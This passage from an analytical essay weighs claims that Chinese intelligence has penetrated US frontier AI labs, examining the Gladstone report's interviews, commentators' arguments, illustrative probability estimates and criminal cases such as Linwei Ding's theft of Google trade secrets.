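The brothers also list public cases which, they say, justified the insiders' concerns. These include phishing e-mails to OpenAI employees, Linwei Ding's thefts from Google, and a breach in which Chinese hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened cloud customers' data. The e-mails are evidence that OpenAI was targeted. Ding's case involved theft but not proven espionage. The Microsoft breach shows how capable the hackers are, but the key did not open a lab's models. Together, these cases fall far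 short of showing that all the labs have been penetrated or that the penetration is severe.

On the podcast, Jeremie Harris no longer hedged the claim. "These labs are CCP penetrated," he said, adding that there was "no way in hell that they're not". The host, Nathan Labenz, did not ask how Harris knew and moved on to whether the labs' mission was ideological.

### Data centres and their parts

Some of the best-supported findings are about sabotage. On the November 2024 visit, former special forces operators walked around the data centre and quickly saw cheap ways to disable it. One of them estimated that an attack would cost $20,000, and the data centre's own security lead estimated that repairs would take six months or more. The brothers watched the operators work and heard both estimates first-hand, but nobody tested the estimates. Some figures also change in the retelling, such as the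 value of the facility at risk, which is $2 billion in the report and $10 billion on the podcast.

Such an attack copies nothing, but the brothers argue that it could lead to theft, because a lab whose secure site was knocked offline might have to move its work somewhere easier to steal from. This is a reasonable inference about a future race, though nobody claims that such a move has happened.

They also warn about signals that computers give off, such as radio emissions, which a spy nearby can sometimes turn back into data. They judge it plausible that some states can take a model's weights directly this way under certain conditions. Others had argued that these signals leak enough data to steal a decryption key but too little to steal a whole model. The brothers redacted the passage explaining their judgment, so readers can't check the inference.

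The point about parts that come only from China is based on what data-centre operators told the brothers. The brothers also write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. Trade records could confirm or refute much of this, so the operators' anonymity matters less here. The public text describes no case of China using such a part to spy on a lab.

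The argument is weaker on Taiwan. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70% of the management chips that monitor servers and keep running when the servers are off. The brothers write that ASPEED should be expected to be a Chinese target already. They call TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, "likely heavily infiltrated" by Chinese spies and saboteurs. As support, they cite lawsuits from 2003 and 2004 in which TSMC accused founders of a Chinese rival of taking its secrets. Both companies are obvious targets, but the brothers infer infiltration from motive and an old commercial dispute.

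They also predict that Chinese suppliers will start delivering more slowly as China diverts parts to its own data centres, and that Americans will blame the delays on high demand. High demand would also cause such delays, so longer waiting times alone could not confirm the prediction.

### Insiders and stolen research

A senior researcher at a leading lab told the brothers that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad and that a "pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals. Intelligence professionals described how China pressures people who have relatives there. They said the pressure may start with a relative's healthcare or career and can escalate to seizing property, imprisoning family members and intimidating people in the United States.

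The most vivid example comes from a former senior national security executive, who said that a power cut at Berkeley had panicked Chinese students in one dormitory because they had to check in at set times and feared that their families would suffer if they didn't. He attributed this to the dormitory's resident adviser, who had talked to counterintelligence staff, so the account is third-hand at best. Even if accurate, it shows that China monitors some students abroad, not that anyone has forced a lab researcher to hand over secrets. The brothers infer that the same pressure would work on researchers. It probably would on some, but they give no example from a lab.

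Their most specific claim of theft concerns Google. A former senior intelligence official told them of non-public cases in which China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students there. An official in that position could have seen the evidence, but the brothers don't say when this happened, who took the research or whether it had anything to do with frontier models. Sharing stolen research with students would also be strange, since it would make discovery much more likely. The account is a lead that Google or the government could check, but the public can't.

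Other testimony describes an opportunity for theft. A former OpenAI researcher said he knew of a flaw that could have given users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and later learned of another that would have let any employee copy weights off the servers unnoticed. He said staff had reported both flaws to security teams and management, who left them unaddressed for months, and he did not know whether they had since been fixed. If accurately reported, this is first-hand testimony of weak defences, and the company's internal messages could confirm it. The brothers add that if the news had reached them, China had likely heard it too. That doesn't follow, because they heard it from a former employee who chose to tell them.

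Perrigo's article describes two further incidents that do not appear in the readable parts of the report. One was a theft from an unnamed company's AI data centre. The other was an attack on a component of a similar site, which would have been offline for months if the attack had succeeded. In the article, the brothers do not say what the thief took or who attempted the attack.

Retellings made the theft sound better established than it was. The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated entry *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* states that the Gladstone report "documents actual past attacks" in which thieves took AI models' intellectual property. The same page rates one copy of the TIME story as an incident and another as only a hazard, on the grounds that no actual harm had been reported. The monitor carries a warning that its entries are not the OECD's official views.

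### Replies from labs and experts

In response to the 2024 allegations, Google DeepMind told The Washington Times that it takes security seriously and that safety has always been central to its work. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper. The year before, DeepMind had told members of Congress, before Gladstone's report came out, that it was rethinking what it published because of how China might use it.

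An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that it was not entirely clear what the claims about the two flaws referred to, that they "appear outdated", and that a board committee oversees the company's security programme. The spokesperson did not deny that the flaws existed, though OpenAI could hardly rebut claims whose details were redacted. The brothers had heard from several researchers that lab security had improved somewhat over the past year, but still thought it completely inadequate against a state.

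Perrigo doesn't quote any data-centre operator in reply. The closest source is the security lead in the report, whose estimate of the repair time supports the brothers' claims about sabotage.

The independent expert in Perrigo's article, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supported the general worry. He pointed out that criminal gangs had gained access to Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that Chinese intelligence services are far more capable than those gangs. This is a good argument that China could break into an AI company, but in the message Perrigo quotes, Allen did not say that China had penetrated every lab.

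### What the interviews can establish

Interviews like these are a good way to find weaknesses. Someone who has broken into guarded buildings for a living can spot ones an engineer would miss, and the owner can test the advice without knowing who gave it. Dozens of sources told the brothers that lab security was poor, which is consistent with what former employees told Reuters.

Testing a lab's security today can't show whether someone breached it last year. Establishing that takes access logs, a forensic report or a confession. Harris and Harris do not describe seeing any of these for a theft from a frontier lab. They also do not report interviewing anyone who had searched a lab for spies and found none, although such a person would have been a useful check on the sources who assumed the worst.

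The number of interviews is also weaker evidence than it looks. Jeremie Harris said on the podcast that the special forces and intelligence specialists they relied on belong to an extremely small, tightly networked community, so several of them may have repeated a story they heard from the same colleague. The brothers could have said how many sources had seen evidence of a breach firsthand, and roughly when it happened, without revealing how to attack a data centre. Those details might have exposed someone in a few cases, but probably not in all.

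Edouard Harris sensibly argued that publishing what they could would let specialists point to particular statements and correct them. Specialists can do this for market shares and repair times, but only people with the unredacted report or access to the brothers' sources could correct the statements about alleged thefts.

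## What outside commentators infer, and how far the inference carries

The outsiders who make the boldest claims mostly reason from what China wants, what its spies can do and how badly start-ups guard their secrets, rather than citing incidents. They conclude that the spies must already be inside the labs. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who are much closer to the labs, share some of these worries but don't draw that conclusion.

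### The speakers and their interests

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in 2024 that he assumed China had fully penetrated the American labs, a remark Aschenbrenner later quoted. Around that time Andreessen was quarrelling online with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who had defended its decision to publish less of its research. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Andreessen warned of modern Rosenbergs passing the labs' secrets to Beijing and concluded that the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately. He then made clear that he did not want nationalisation. He was mocking OpenAI's turn to secrecy, and the assumption of full penetration suited that purpose, since hiding research from the public achieves little if China already has it.

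His business partner, Horowitz, made the same connection two years later in *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), calling it a delusion to think that Google and OpenAI could keep secrets while employing so many Chinese nationals. Their firm invests in AI start-ups, many of which would benefit from good models that anyone can download. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, said during the 2024 quarrel that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property, which is a claim only that theft would be easy.

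Josh Steinman, a former White House cybersecurity official, bet in May 2025 that several foreign intelligence services had completely penetrated OpenAI. His old job would have taught him how such services work, but he held it before ChatGPT existed. He has since co-founded a cybersecurity company, which benefits when customers fear hackers. Nobody could settle his bet without OpenAI's logs or a foreign service's files.

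Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, made a much milder claim. He called Chinese spying on American technology firms "a huge problem" and singled out developers of large language models. The quotation comes from Splice Today's *America’s AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question* (2026), an opinion column that doesn't give the date or occasion of the remark. Palantir supplies the Pentagon and was the main channel through which the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude, according to Mathews (2026), so Karp may well talk to officials who read classified reports. He also has a commercial quarrel with the labs. In Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026), he complains that they charge too much and says chief executives tell him they get "no value" from business AI tools. In any case, his remark doesn't imply that the labs are thoroughly penetrated, since spying can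 be a huge problem even for companies that mostly fend it off.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that thieves may be succeeding in stealing the industry's secrets. Arnold reports that Amodei has also publicly called Chinese industrial espionage a primary concern for the leading labs. Amodei is better placed than any investor to know about a theft, at least from his own company, so it matters that he hedged. He might have been protecting an investigation or Anthropic's reputation, or he might not have known, which is normal for an executive whose security team has found nothing and whose opponents are good at hiding. Such warnings can also help Anthropic, because it has pressed Washington to restrict chip exports to China.

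Christiano spoke in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety in Toronto. "We are not able to adequately secure AI developments," he said, according to Hayes, in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. According to the introduction to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. A member of that committee presumably knows a good deal about OpenAI's defences and has no obvious reason to make them sound worse than they are, but he was speaking for himself and wants AI development to slow down. His remark is about defences and doesn't allege a theft.

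Christiano also asked his audience to imagine that further progress looked dangerous and Americans wanted to slow down. If models or algorithms had already leaked to China, the United States would have to either build technology it considered unsafe or risk falling behind a rival with the same secrets. Coxon drew almost the opposite lesson, arguing that slower American labs would mean slower Chinese ones. Coxon's argument holds if Chinese labs depend on a steady supply of stolen work, but Christiano's concern applies if they have already stolen enough to carry on alone.

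These speakers also influence how others describe the labs. In 2025, Arnold quoted Andreessen's Swiss-cheese line without naming him, immediately before citing Gladstone's report. A reader could easily mistake the investor's jibe for one of the report's findings.

### From motive to presence

These commentators all argue that China wants the labs' secrets, that its intelligence services can get them, and that the labs' defences are weak. From this they conclude that Chinese agents or hackers are already inside the labs.

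Splice Today makes the argument almost entirely by analogy. The column opens with Eileen Wang, who resigned as mayor of Arcadia, a Los Angeles suburb of 56,000 people, and agreed to plead guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China. The columnist reasons that if Beijing thought Arcadia worth the effort, it would be absurd to believe it had placed nobody in the labs. But prosecutors say Wang posted propaganda on a sham news site, which is probably easier than copying a lab's code. Her case is evidence that Chinese officials recruit widely, but we can infer little from it about how often they succeed against harder targets.

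China may have had less motive to steal AI than people usually assume. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a congressional commission in April that until recently China had only limited reasons to do so. He thought this was changing because the best models were starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. The AI company XBow, for instance, had topped a ranking of people and firms that find software flaws for rewards. He also noted that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model. A Chinese engineer could learn a lot about earlier models by using them, but has much more reason to steal a model that its developer withholds.

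China's leaders certainly seem interested in AI now. *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, described AI as "the main battleground in global technological competition". The timing matters because it can take years to recruit an agent and place them in a trusted job. If the labs became a top priority only in 2025 or 2026, the MSS might have nobody senior in place yet, though its hackers could have responded faster. Splice Today cites an older motive, a national strategy called Military-Civil Fusion that directs civilian AI advances into military use. That strategy shows a general appetite for technology, but not how high a priority OpenAI was in 2023.

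The second premise, ability, is the best supported. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* quotes an FBI director as saying that China's hacking operation was bigger than that of "every major nation combined". Arnold cites former FBI director Christopher Wray's statement that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours. That is about 730 a year, but the figure covers every kind of target and counts investigations, not confirmed spies. Even a huge service has to choose among its targets, which include armies, telephone networks and governments as well as the labs.

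Former employees, Gladstone's sources and now Christiano support the third premise, although the defences have been changing. Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that OpenAI installed the scanners after saying that Chinese rivals had targeted it. More importantly, weak defences only show what would happen if a capable intelligence service tried. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, included that condition when he told Vox, "If China wants to get the stuff, China will get the stuff" (quoted by Nelson in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Shows How Easily America's AI Secrets Could Slip Out*).

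Some commentators treat the number of Chinese staff as further evidence. Splice Today notes that seven of the first eleven people Meta hired for its Superintelligence Labs came from China. The columnist accepts that most such researchers are not spies, but still wants companies to employ more American-born talent. A count of Chinese-born staff roughly indicates how many people China might try to pressure through their families, but not how many it has recruited.

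### The record in Silicon Valley

The commentators can point to a case from the late 1980s, which Dorfman and Cadell first reported in The Washington Post. FBI agents in San Francisco identified a suspected Chinese operative at a Silicon Valley firm that did classified research with military applications. They asked the chief executive for help, followed the man and tapped his phone. Eventually they caught him trying to fly to Beijing with a smuggled computer disk. The company then refused to cooperate with a prosecution because it didn't want bad press, and federal officials dropped the matter.

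The story relies largely on LaRae Quy, a former FBI counterintelligence agent who worked on the case, and no court tested the evidence. If her account is right, a suspected Chinese agent worked at a firm whose classified contracts should have required much stricter vetting than an AI lab does today, and the public heard nothing for almost forty years. This supports the view that a lack of public reports is weak evidence against penetration. But the FBI found him and was able to watch him. The account doesn't cover what he had sent to China earlier or whether anyone replaced him, so it is evidence of a single compromise at most.

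Other cases in the article have less to do with the labs. FBI officials believe that Christine Fang, who cultivated politicians around San Francisco Bay from 2011 to 2015, worked for the MSS. In the most recent case, US intelligence officials suspect Alice Huang of working for China. She was a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that bought Nvidia's chips, and reportedly had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. According to President Trump, Jensen Huang said he had no idea she was a spy. Beijing calls the allegations slander. Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?* reports that Nvidia's board brought Jensen Huang back 11 days after he resigned and said that senior US officials saw no national security risk in his return.

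Neither woman worked at a frontier lab, though a spy close to Nvidia's chief executive could learn a great deal, because Nvidia makes the chips on which labs train models. The Nvidia case is more useful as evidence of official secrecy, since Trump reportedly kept the information to himself for a year for fear of hurting the company.

James Comey made an even broader claim in 2014, when he was director of the FBI. He said there were two kinds of big American companies, those the Chinese had hacked and those that didn't know the Chinese had hacked them. Taken literally, this means the Chinese had hacked every big American company. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed at the time.

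His remark is still a useful warning that large companies often miss break-ins. But a break-in can mean anything from one stolen password to years of access to the design department. The outsider who got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 took details from discussions of its technology but didn't reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). If Chinese hackers really had broken into every big American company by 2014, they evidently didn't take everything that mattered, since Chinese manufacturers were still struggling years later to match the best American chips and jet engines.

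### What the numbers can deliver

None of these commentators has published an estimate of how many Chinese agents a lab is likely to employ, and the inference depends heavily on that estimate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lab has 5,000 staff and each independently has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being a Chinese agent. The chance that the lab employs at least one agent is then 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^5,000, or about 92%. If the chance for each person is 1 in 20,000, it falls to about 22%. No published evidence helps us choose between these two rates.

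Many agents would be unable to take a lab's core secrets. If only one in ten could reach them unnoticed, then under the higher rate the lab would have 2.5 agents on average but only 0.25 with that access, and about a 22% chance of having at least one such agent. So motive, ability and weak defences can make a single compromise likely without making ongoing access likely.

The number of labs the claim covers also matters. Among five labs like this one, again treated as independent, the chance that at least one has an agent with unnoticed access to core secrets is about 71%, and the chance that all five do is about 1 in 1,900. Andreessen and Gladstone both made their claims about all the labs.

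Real spying would violate the assumption of independence, because an agent might recommend friends for jobs or the MSS might place a team. If agents always came in groups of five and the average number of agents was still 2.5, the chance of having any agents would fall from 92% to about 39%.

Uncertainty about Chinese policy has a similar effect. Suppose China is equally likely to have a programme that makes 1 in 1,000 employees an agent or to have no such programme. The average is still 1 in 2,000, but the chance of at least one agent at the lab is now only about 50%. The same uncertainty also makes the labs' risks correlated, because a programme that put agents into one lab would probably put them into others. The chance that all five have an agent with such access is therefore much higher than 1 in 1,900, and the chance that at least one does is lower than 71%.

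### One well-placed agent

The commentators' best reply is that China needs only one agent in the right place, and Andreessen's comparison with atomic espionage supports this well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the design of the plutonium bomb, despite much tighter security than any AI lab has. The MSS would also concentrate on people with good access rather than choose employees at random. If half of its agents could reach core secrets unnoticed, the chance of at least one such agent in the 5,000-person lab would rise from 22% to about 71%.

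An agent with a modest job could also give others access. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA China analyst, told Dorfman and Cadell that Alice Huang would not have needed to do much spying herself to be extremely valuable. He said she could have bugged the phones that Jensen Huang would then have carried into the Oval Office. At a lab, a receptionist might plug in a device that lets hackers in. The staff calculation also leaves out hackers who work without inside help. If they had a 30% chance of gaining standing access, independently of any insider, the total chance would rise from 22% to about 45%.

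Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argues in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a spy doesn't have to steal a whole model, because it is useful just to learn what a company is working on and who its partners are. She is right, and this makes a damaging compromise more likely. But a list of partners is not a core secret, so her argument makes penetration easier to establish partly by lowering the standard for it.

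How much one agent can achieve depends on how long the secret stays valuable. A bomb design is useful for years, so Fuchs could do lasting damage in a few meetings. Labs keep replacing their models and improving their methods, so China would need to keep its agent in place or find successors. An agent with a one-in-five chance each year of leaving, losing access or getting caught has only about a 50% chance of still being in place after three years. A single theft could still be enough if the agent took a method that let Chinese developers continue without further help. Christiano asked his audience to imagine a similar leak.

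## What criminal cases and public accusations show

The two main US criminal cases about insiders at frontier labs concern Linwei Ding, who worked at Google, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, who worked at OpenAI. A jury found that Ding stole trade secrets from Google, but the judge ruled that prosecutors had not proved he did it to benefit the Chinese government. Alfozan's case has no reported link to China. No publicly known US charge names both a Chinese intelligence service and a frontier lab.

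### What Ding took

Ding wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centres. His job gave him access to confidential material about the data centres' hardware and software. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded that material to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

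He needed no hacking skill. He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google logged certain transfers out of its network, and prosecutors said using Notes helped him avoid immediate detection.

Press reports give different totals for the theft because they count different things. Early coverage mentions 500 files, and the 2025 indictment cites more than 1,000. By 2026 the government's figure was 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of these contained trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

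Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concerned the tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's AI chip, and the machines and software around it. Two concerned Google's GPU systems, and two concerned a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. The instructions Ding took for building and running the supercomputer matter a great deal to an AI lab. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and rents TPUs to Anthropic. But none of the seven categories covered training methods or model weights, and without the weights, a thief with all of Ding's files still couldn't run Gemini.

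Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that only employees whose duties related to the trade secrets had access to them, but Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. The jury must have thought Google's precautions were reasonable, since the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. If the defence's number is right, a Chinese service looking for those documents would have had a very large number of people it could try to recruit.

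### A job search that led to Chinese state bodies

The trial record shows an ambitious engineer looking for a better job. The Wire China, a business magazine covering the Chinese economy, reviewed the messages that prosecutors showed the jury. Ding began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020, more than a year after he joined Google. From 2021 to early 2022, the recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success. One thought he had too little experience in GPU development, and another worried that Google built so much of its own infrastructure that its engineers might not adapt elsewhere.

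In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. He uploaded his first batch of files that month. In June Yuan offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. In August Yuan sent him a screenshot mentioning Google's internal document library and asked him to tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that what he knew would not be once he left the job. Employees who change companies often make that distinction, but Ding had hundreds of the documents in a private account.

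Ding and Yuan failed to raise money from several well-known Chinese investors, and Ding left Rongshu in April 2023. He then founded his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups. Prosecutors said he created a fake referee by setting up an e-mail account in the name of a Google vice-president he had never met and downloading a program that changes the user's voice. In November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that fewer than ten people in the world could build computing systems as large as the one he had worked on at Google.

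Ding's contacts with the Chinese state began that autumn. He told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan under certain conditions. He listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a ministry's think tank as prospective customers. In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Each time, he was seeking money or customers, and nobody has produced a message in which an official told him what to steal.

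It isn't clear that the 14,000 pages of stolen files reached anyone. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded them, or that he opened them after uploading them to his account. The nearest thing to a disclosure was a demonstration video he gave to MiraclePlus, a small leak by comparison. Prosecutors said Ding explained technology that Google had built in the video, and according to access logs, a MiraclePlus executive watched it. Ding's lawyers said Zhisuan is now defunct.

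An intelligence service would normally want a source at Google to stay there and keep quiet. Ding spent three years trying to leave and then promoted himself on stage, so it is unlikely that the MSS was running him. This doesn't rule out indirect involvement, since an intelligence officer can work through a recruiter or an investor without the engineer knowing.

His history also suggests that stricter hiring checks would not have stopped him. He had lived in the United States since 2010, earned a master's degree there and worked for two American chip-design companies. His conversations with the recruiter began only after Google hired him.

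### How Google found out

Google first noticed Ding's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account while in China, The Wire China reports. Some contained information about employees, so Google's security staff suspected that he meant to change jobs and take colleagues with him. Bradley Fuller, an investigator at Google, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google files he held, and Fuller closed the case.

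Google also had software that compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. At Ding's request, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December.

On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Investigators then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI raided his home on 6 January 2024, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

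Google discovered Ding's first upload more than 19 months after he made it. Its logs contained the evidence throughout, but nobody examined them in a way that revealed it. Even the first investigation missed the main theft and ended with a written promise from Ding. Google caught him largely because he promoted himself in public, which an agent trained by the MSS would be unlikely to do. The case supports the fear that a careful insider could take a great deal from a large AI company without being noticed.

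The Google case also gives some reason to think that old thefts can be found. Once Google's investigators searched the right records, they could quickly trace eleven months of uploads. A lab with similar logs could check them for past thefts by upload, although the logs would not show whether an employee had photographed a screen.

### What economic espionage means in law

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences, and prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of each, one for each category of trade secret. Section 1832 covers ordinary theft. The thief must intend the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and must know or intend that the theft will injure the owner. Each count under this section carries a maximum sentence of ten years.

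Section 1831 covers economic espionage and carries a maximum of 15 years in prison per count. The thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality". *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, notes that the Act defines the last term broadly. It covers any body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. Many Chinese companies and universities could qualify.

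The jury therefore did not have to find that an intelligence service had directed Ding. In 2025 he had tried to get the charges dismissed, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the text of section 1831 requires no such contact, even though its title includes the word "espionage", according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He also ruled that the thief need not hand anything over, and that the benefit to the foreign government could be reputational, strategic or tactical as well as economic.

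On that reading, an engineer who stole chip designs entirely on his own, planning to sell a supercomputer to a state-owned company, could be guilty of economic espionage. So even a conviction upheld on every appeal would not show that the MSS had an agent at Google.

Chhabria let the charges go ahead mainly because an internal memo showed Zhisuan marketing itself to public universities and city governments. He was already sceptical of the broader theory that Ding wanted to advance China's national goals in AI, and called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself.

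### The verdict and what was left of it

On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation. The Department of Justice's press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, quotes the FBI's head of counterintelligence, who called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Prosecutors had argued that Ding intended to assist one body controlled by the Chinese government with an AI supercomputer and to collaborate with another on custom chips.

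The dates were the weakness in the prosecutors' case. The theft counts covered uploads between June 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence about state bodies came from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria told prosecutors it was very hard to conclude that Ding had the required intent in April "based on what he did in September or October".

Prosecutors responded that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. They also argued that his download of the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was certainly courting those bodies, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria thought the first argument lacked evidence. On the second, he said prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was itself a theft.

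The judge first upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his 29 June order, which refers to "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August.

The acquittal was narrow. Chhabria ruled on what Ding knew or intended while he was uploading files, and the way prosecutors presented the case counted against them. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said the government could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" about the December download. That might have saved the espionage counts, but it would not have shown that Ding spied for the Chinese state. Chhabria saw no government ties among Ding's colleagues in China.

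The judge described the theft itself in two different ways. *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) summarizes his August ruling as finding that the evidence showed the theft to be "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Less than two weeks later, at sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A theft can be both persistent and poorly planned, but the two descriptions suggest very different adversaries.

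On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, but the judge thought that range didn't reflect how serious the offence was. Ding must also pay Google's losses of more than $189,000 and a fine, which Mint reports as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports as $2,500.

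The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed his own conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. An appeals court could reinstate the jury's espionage verdict without a new trial.

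It is also unclear whether MiraclePlus invested in Zhisuan. Prosecutors wrote that Ding signed an agreement on 20 November 2023 giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. After Washington imposed sanctions on both companies in October 2026, MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Ding signed the agreement but the money never arrived.

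### The recorder at OpenAI

US agents arrested Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, over an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The recorder came to light on 30 September 2026. Alfozan faces one charge, which he denies. His reported foreign contact is a Saudi royal.

This case involves a suspected insider at an American lab, but it shouldn't be counted as suspected Chinese infiltration because no link to China has been reported. If prosecutors prove their allegations, they will have shown that an engineer could bug a room where OpenAI's leaders talked. A Chinese agent could presumably have done the same, but that is again an inference from weak defences.

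Agents arrested Alfozan within weeks of the recorder's discovery, and the public learned of the case while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. Labs and investigators have reasons to keep such discoveries secret, but evidently don't always do so.

### The accusation around Nvidia

The claim that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence while close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has drawn more attention than either prosecution. So far it rests on the reported suspicions of American officials and on President Trump's account, and Beijing denies it.

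Nvidia supplies chips to the labs but is not a lab itself. If the suspicion is correct, the affair would show that Chinese intelligence can get near the head of a company that every lab depends on. He might know how many chips each lab has ordered, and perhaps when it plans to train its next model, but he would have no obvious reason to know how that model works.

### What a case naming a Chinese service looks like

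American prosecutors name Chinese intelligence officers when they have the evidence. In 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of the MSS's Jiangsu branch, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. He had invited one of the company's engineers to China and then asked him for increasingly sensitive material. GE worked with the FBI, agents lured Xu to Belgium, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. No public case about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has anything comparable to the named officer, named target and messages between officer and employee in Xu's case.

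The public record can also show the Chinese state ordering a theft through companies. Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, to obtain DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Between 1998 and 2011 he allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million with the state-owned Pangang Group. A jury convicted him in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years. Ding's prosecutors lacked evidence of contracts and payments like these.

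The government never convicted Pangang itself. It charged the company in 2012, then spent years arguing about how to serve a summons on it and whether it had immunity, and won most of those arguments. The trial opened on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department permanently dropped the charges without giving a reason in its notice.

The public record on frontier labs contains one proven theft with a Chinese commercial beneficiary and none for a Chinese intelligence service. If the FBI was right that Ding's was the first AI-related conviction for economic espionage, the August ruling left no such convictions. The true numbers may be higher, but these figures don't support a claim that compromises recur, let alone that China has ongoing access.

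### The cost of suspicion without proof

The Justice Department stepped up its search for Chinese spies in 2018 with the China Initiative, which gave priority to economic espionage and other threats linked to China. It ended the program in February 2022. In 2021 MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 cases under the Initiative, with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because many of the others were abroad, beyond the reach of American courts. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

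Many of the cases against academics did not allege theft. The American Institute of Physics reported in its science policy news that a number of them rested solely on the claim that a scientist had concealed ties to Chinese institutions. The Justice Department argued that this concealment was part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research. That may have been true of some scientists, but failing to disclose a tie on a grant form is poor evidence that a scientist passed on secrets.

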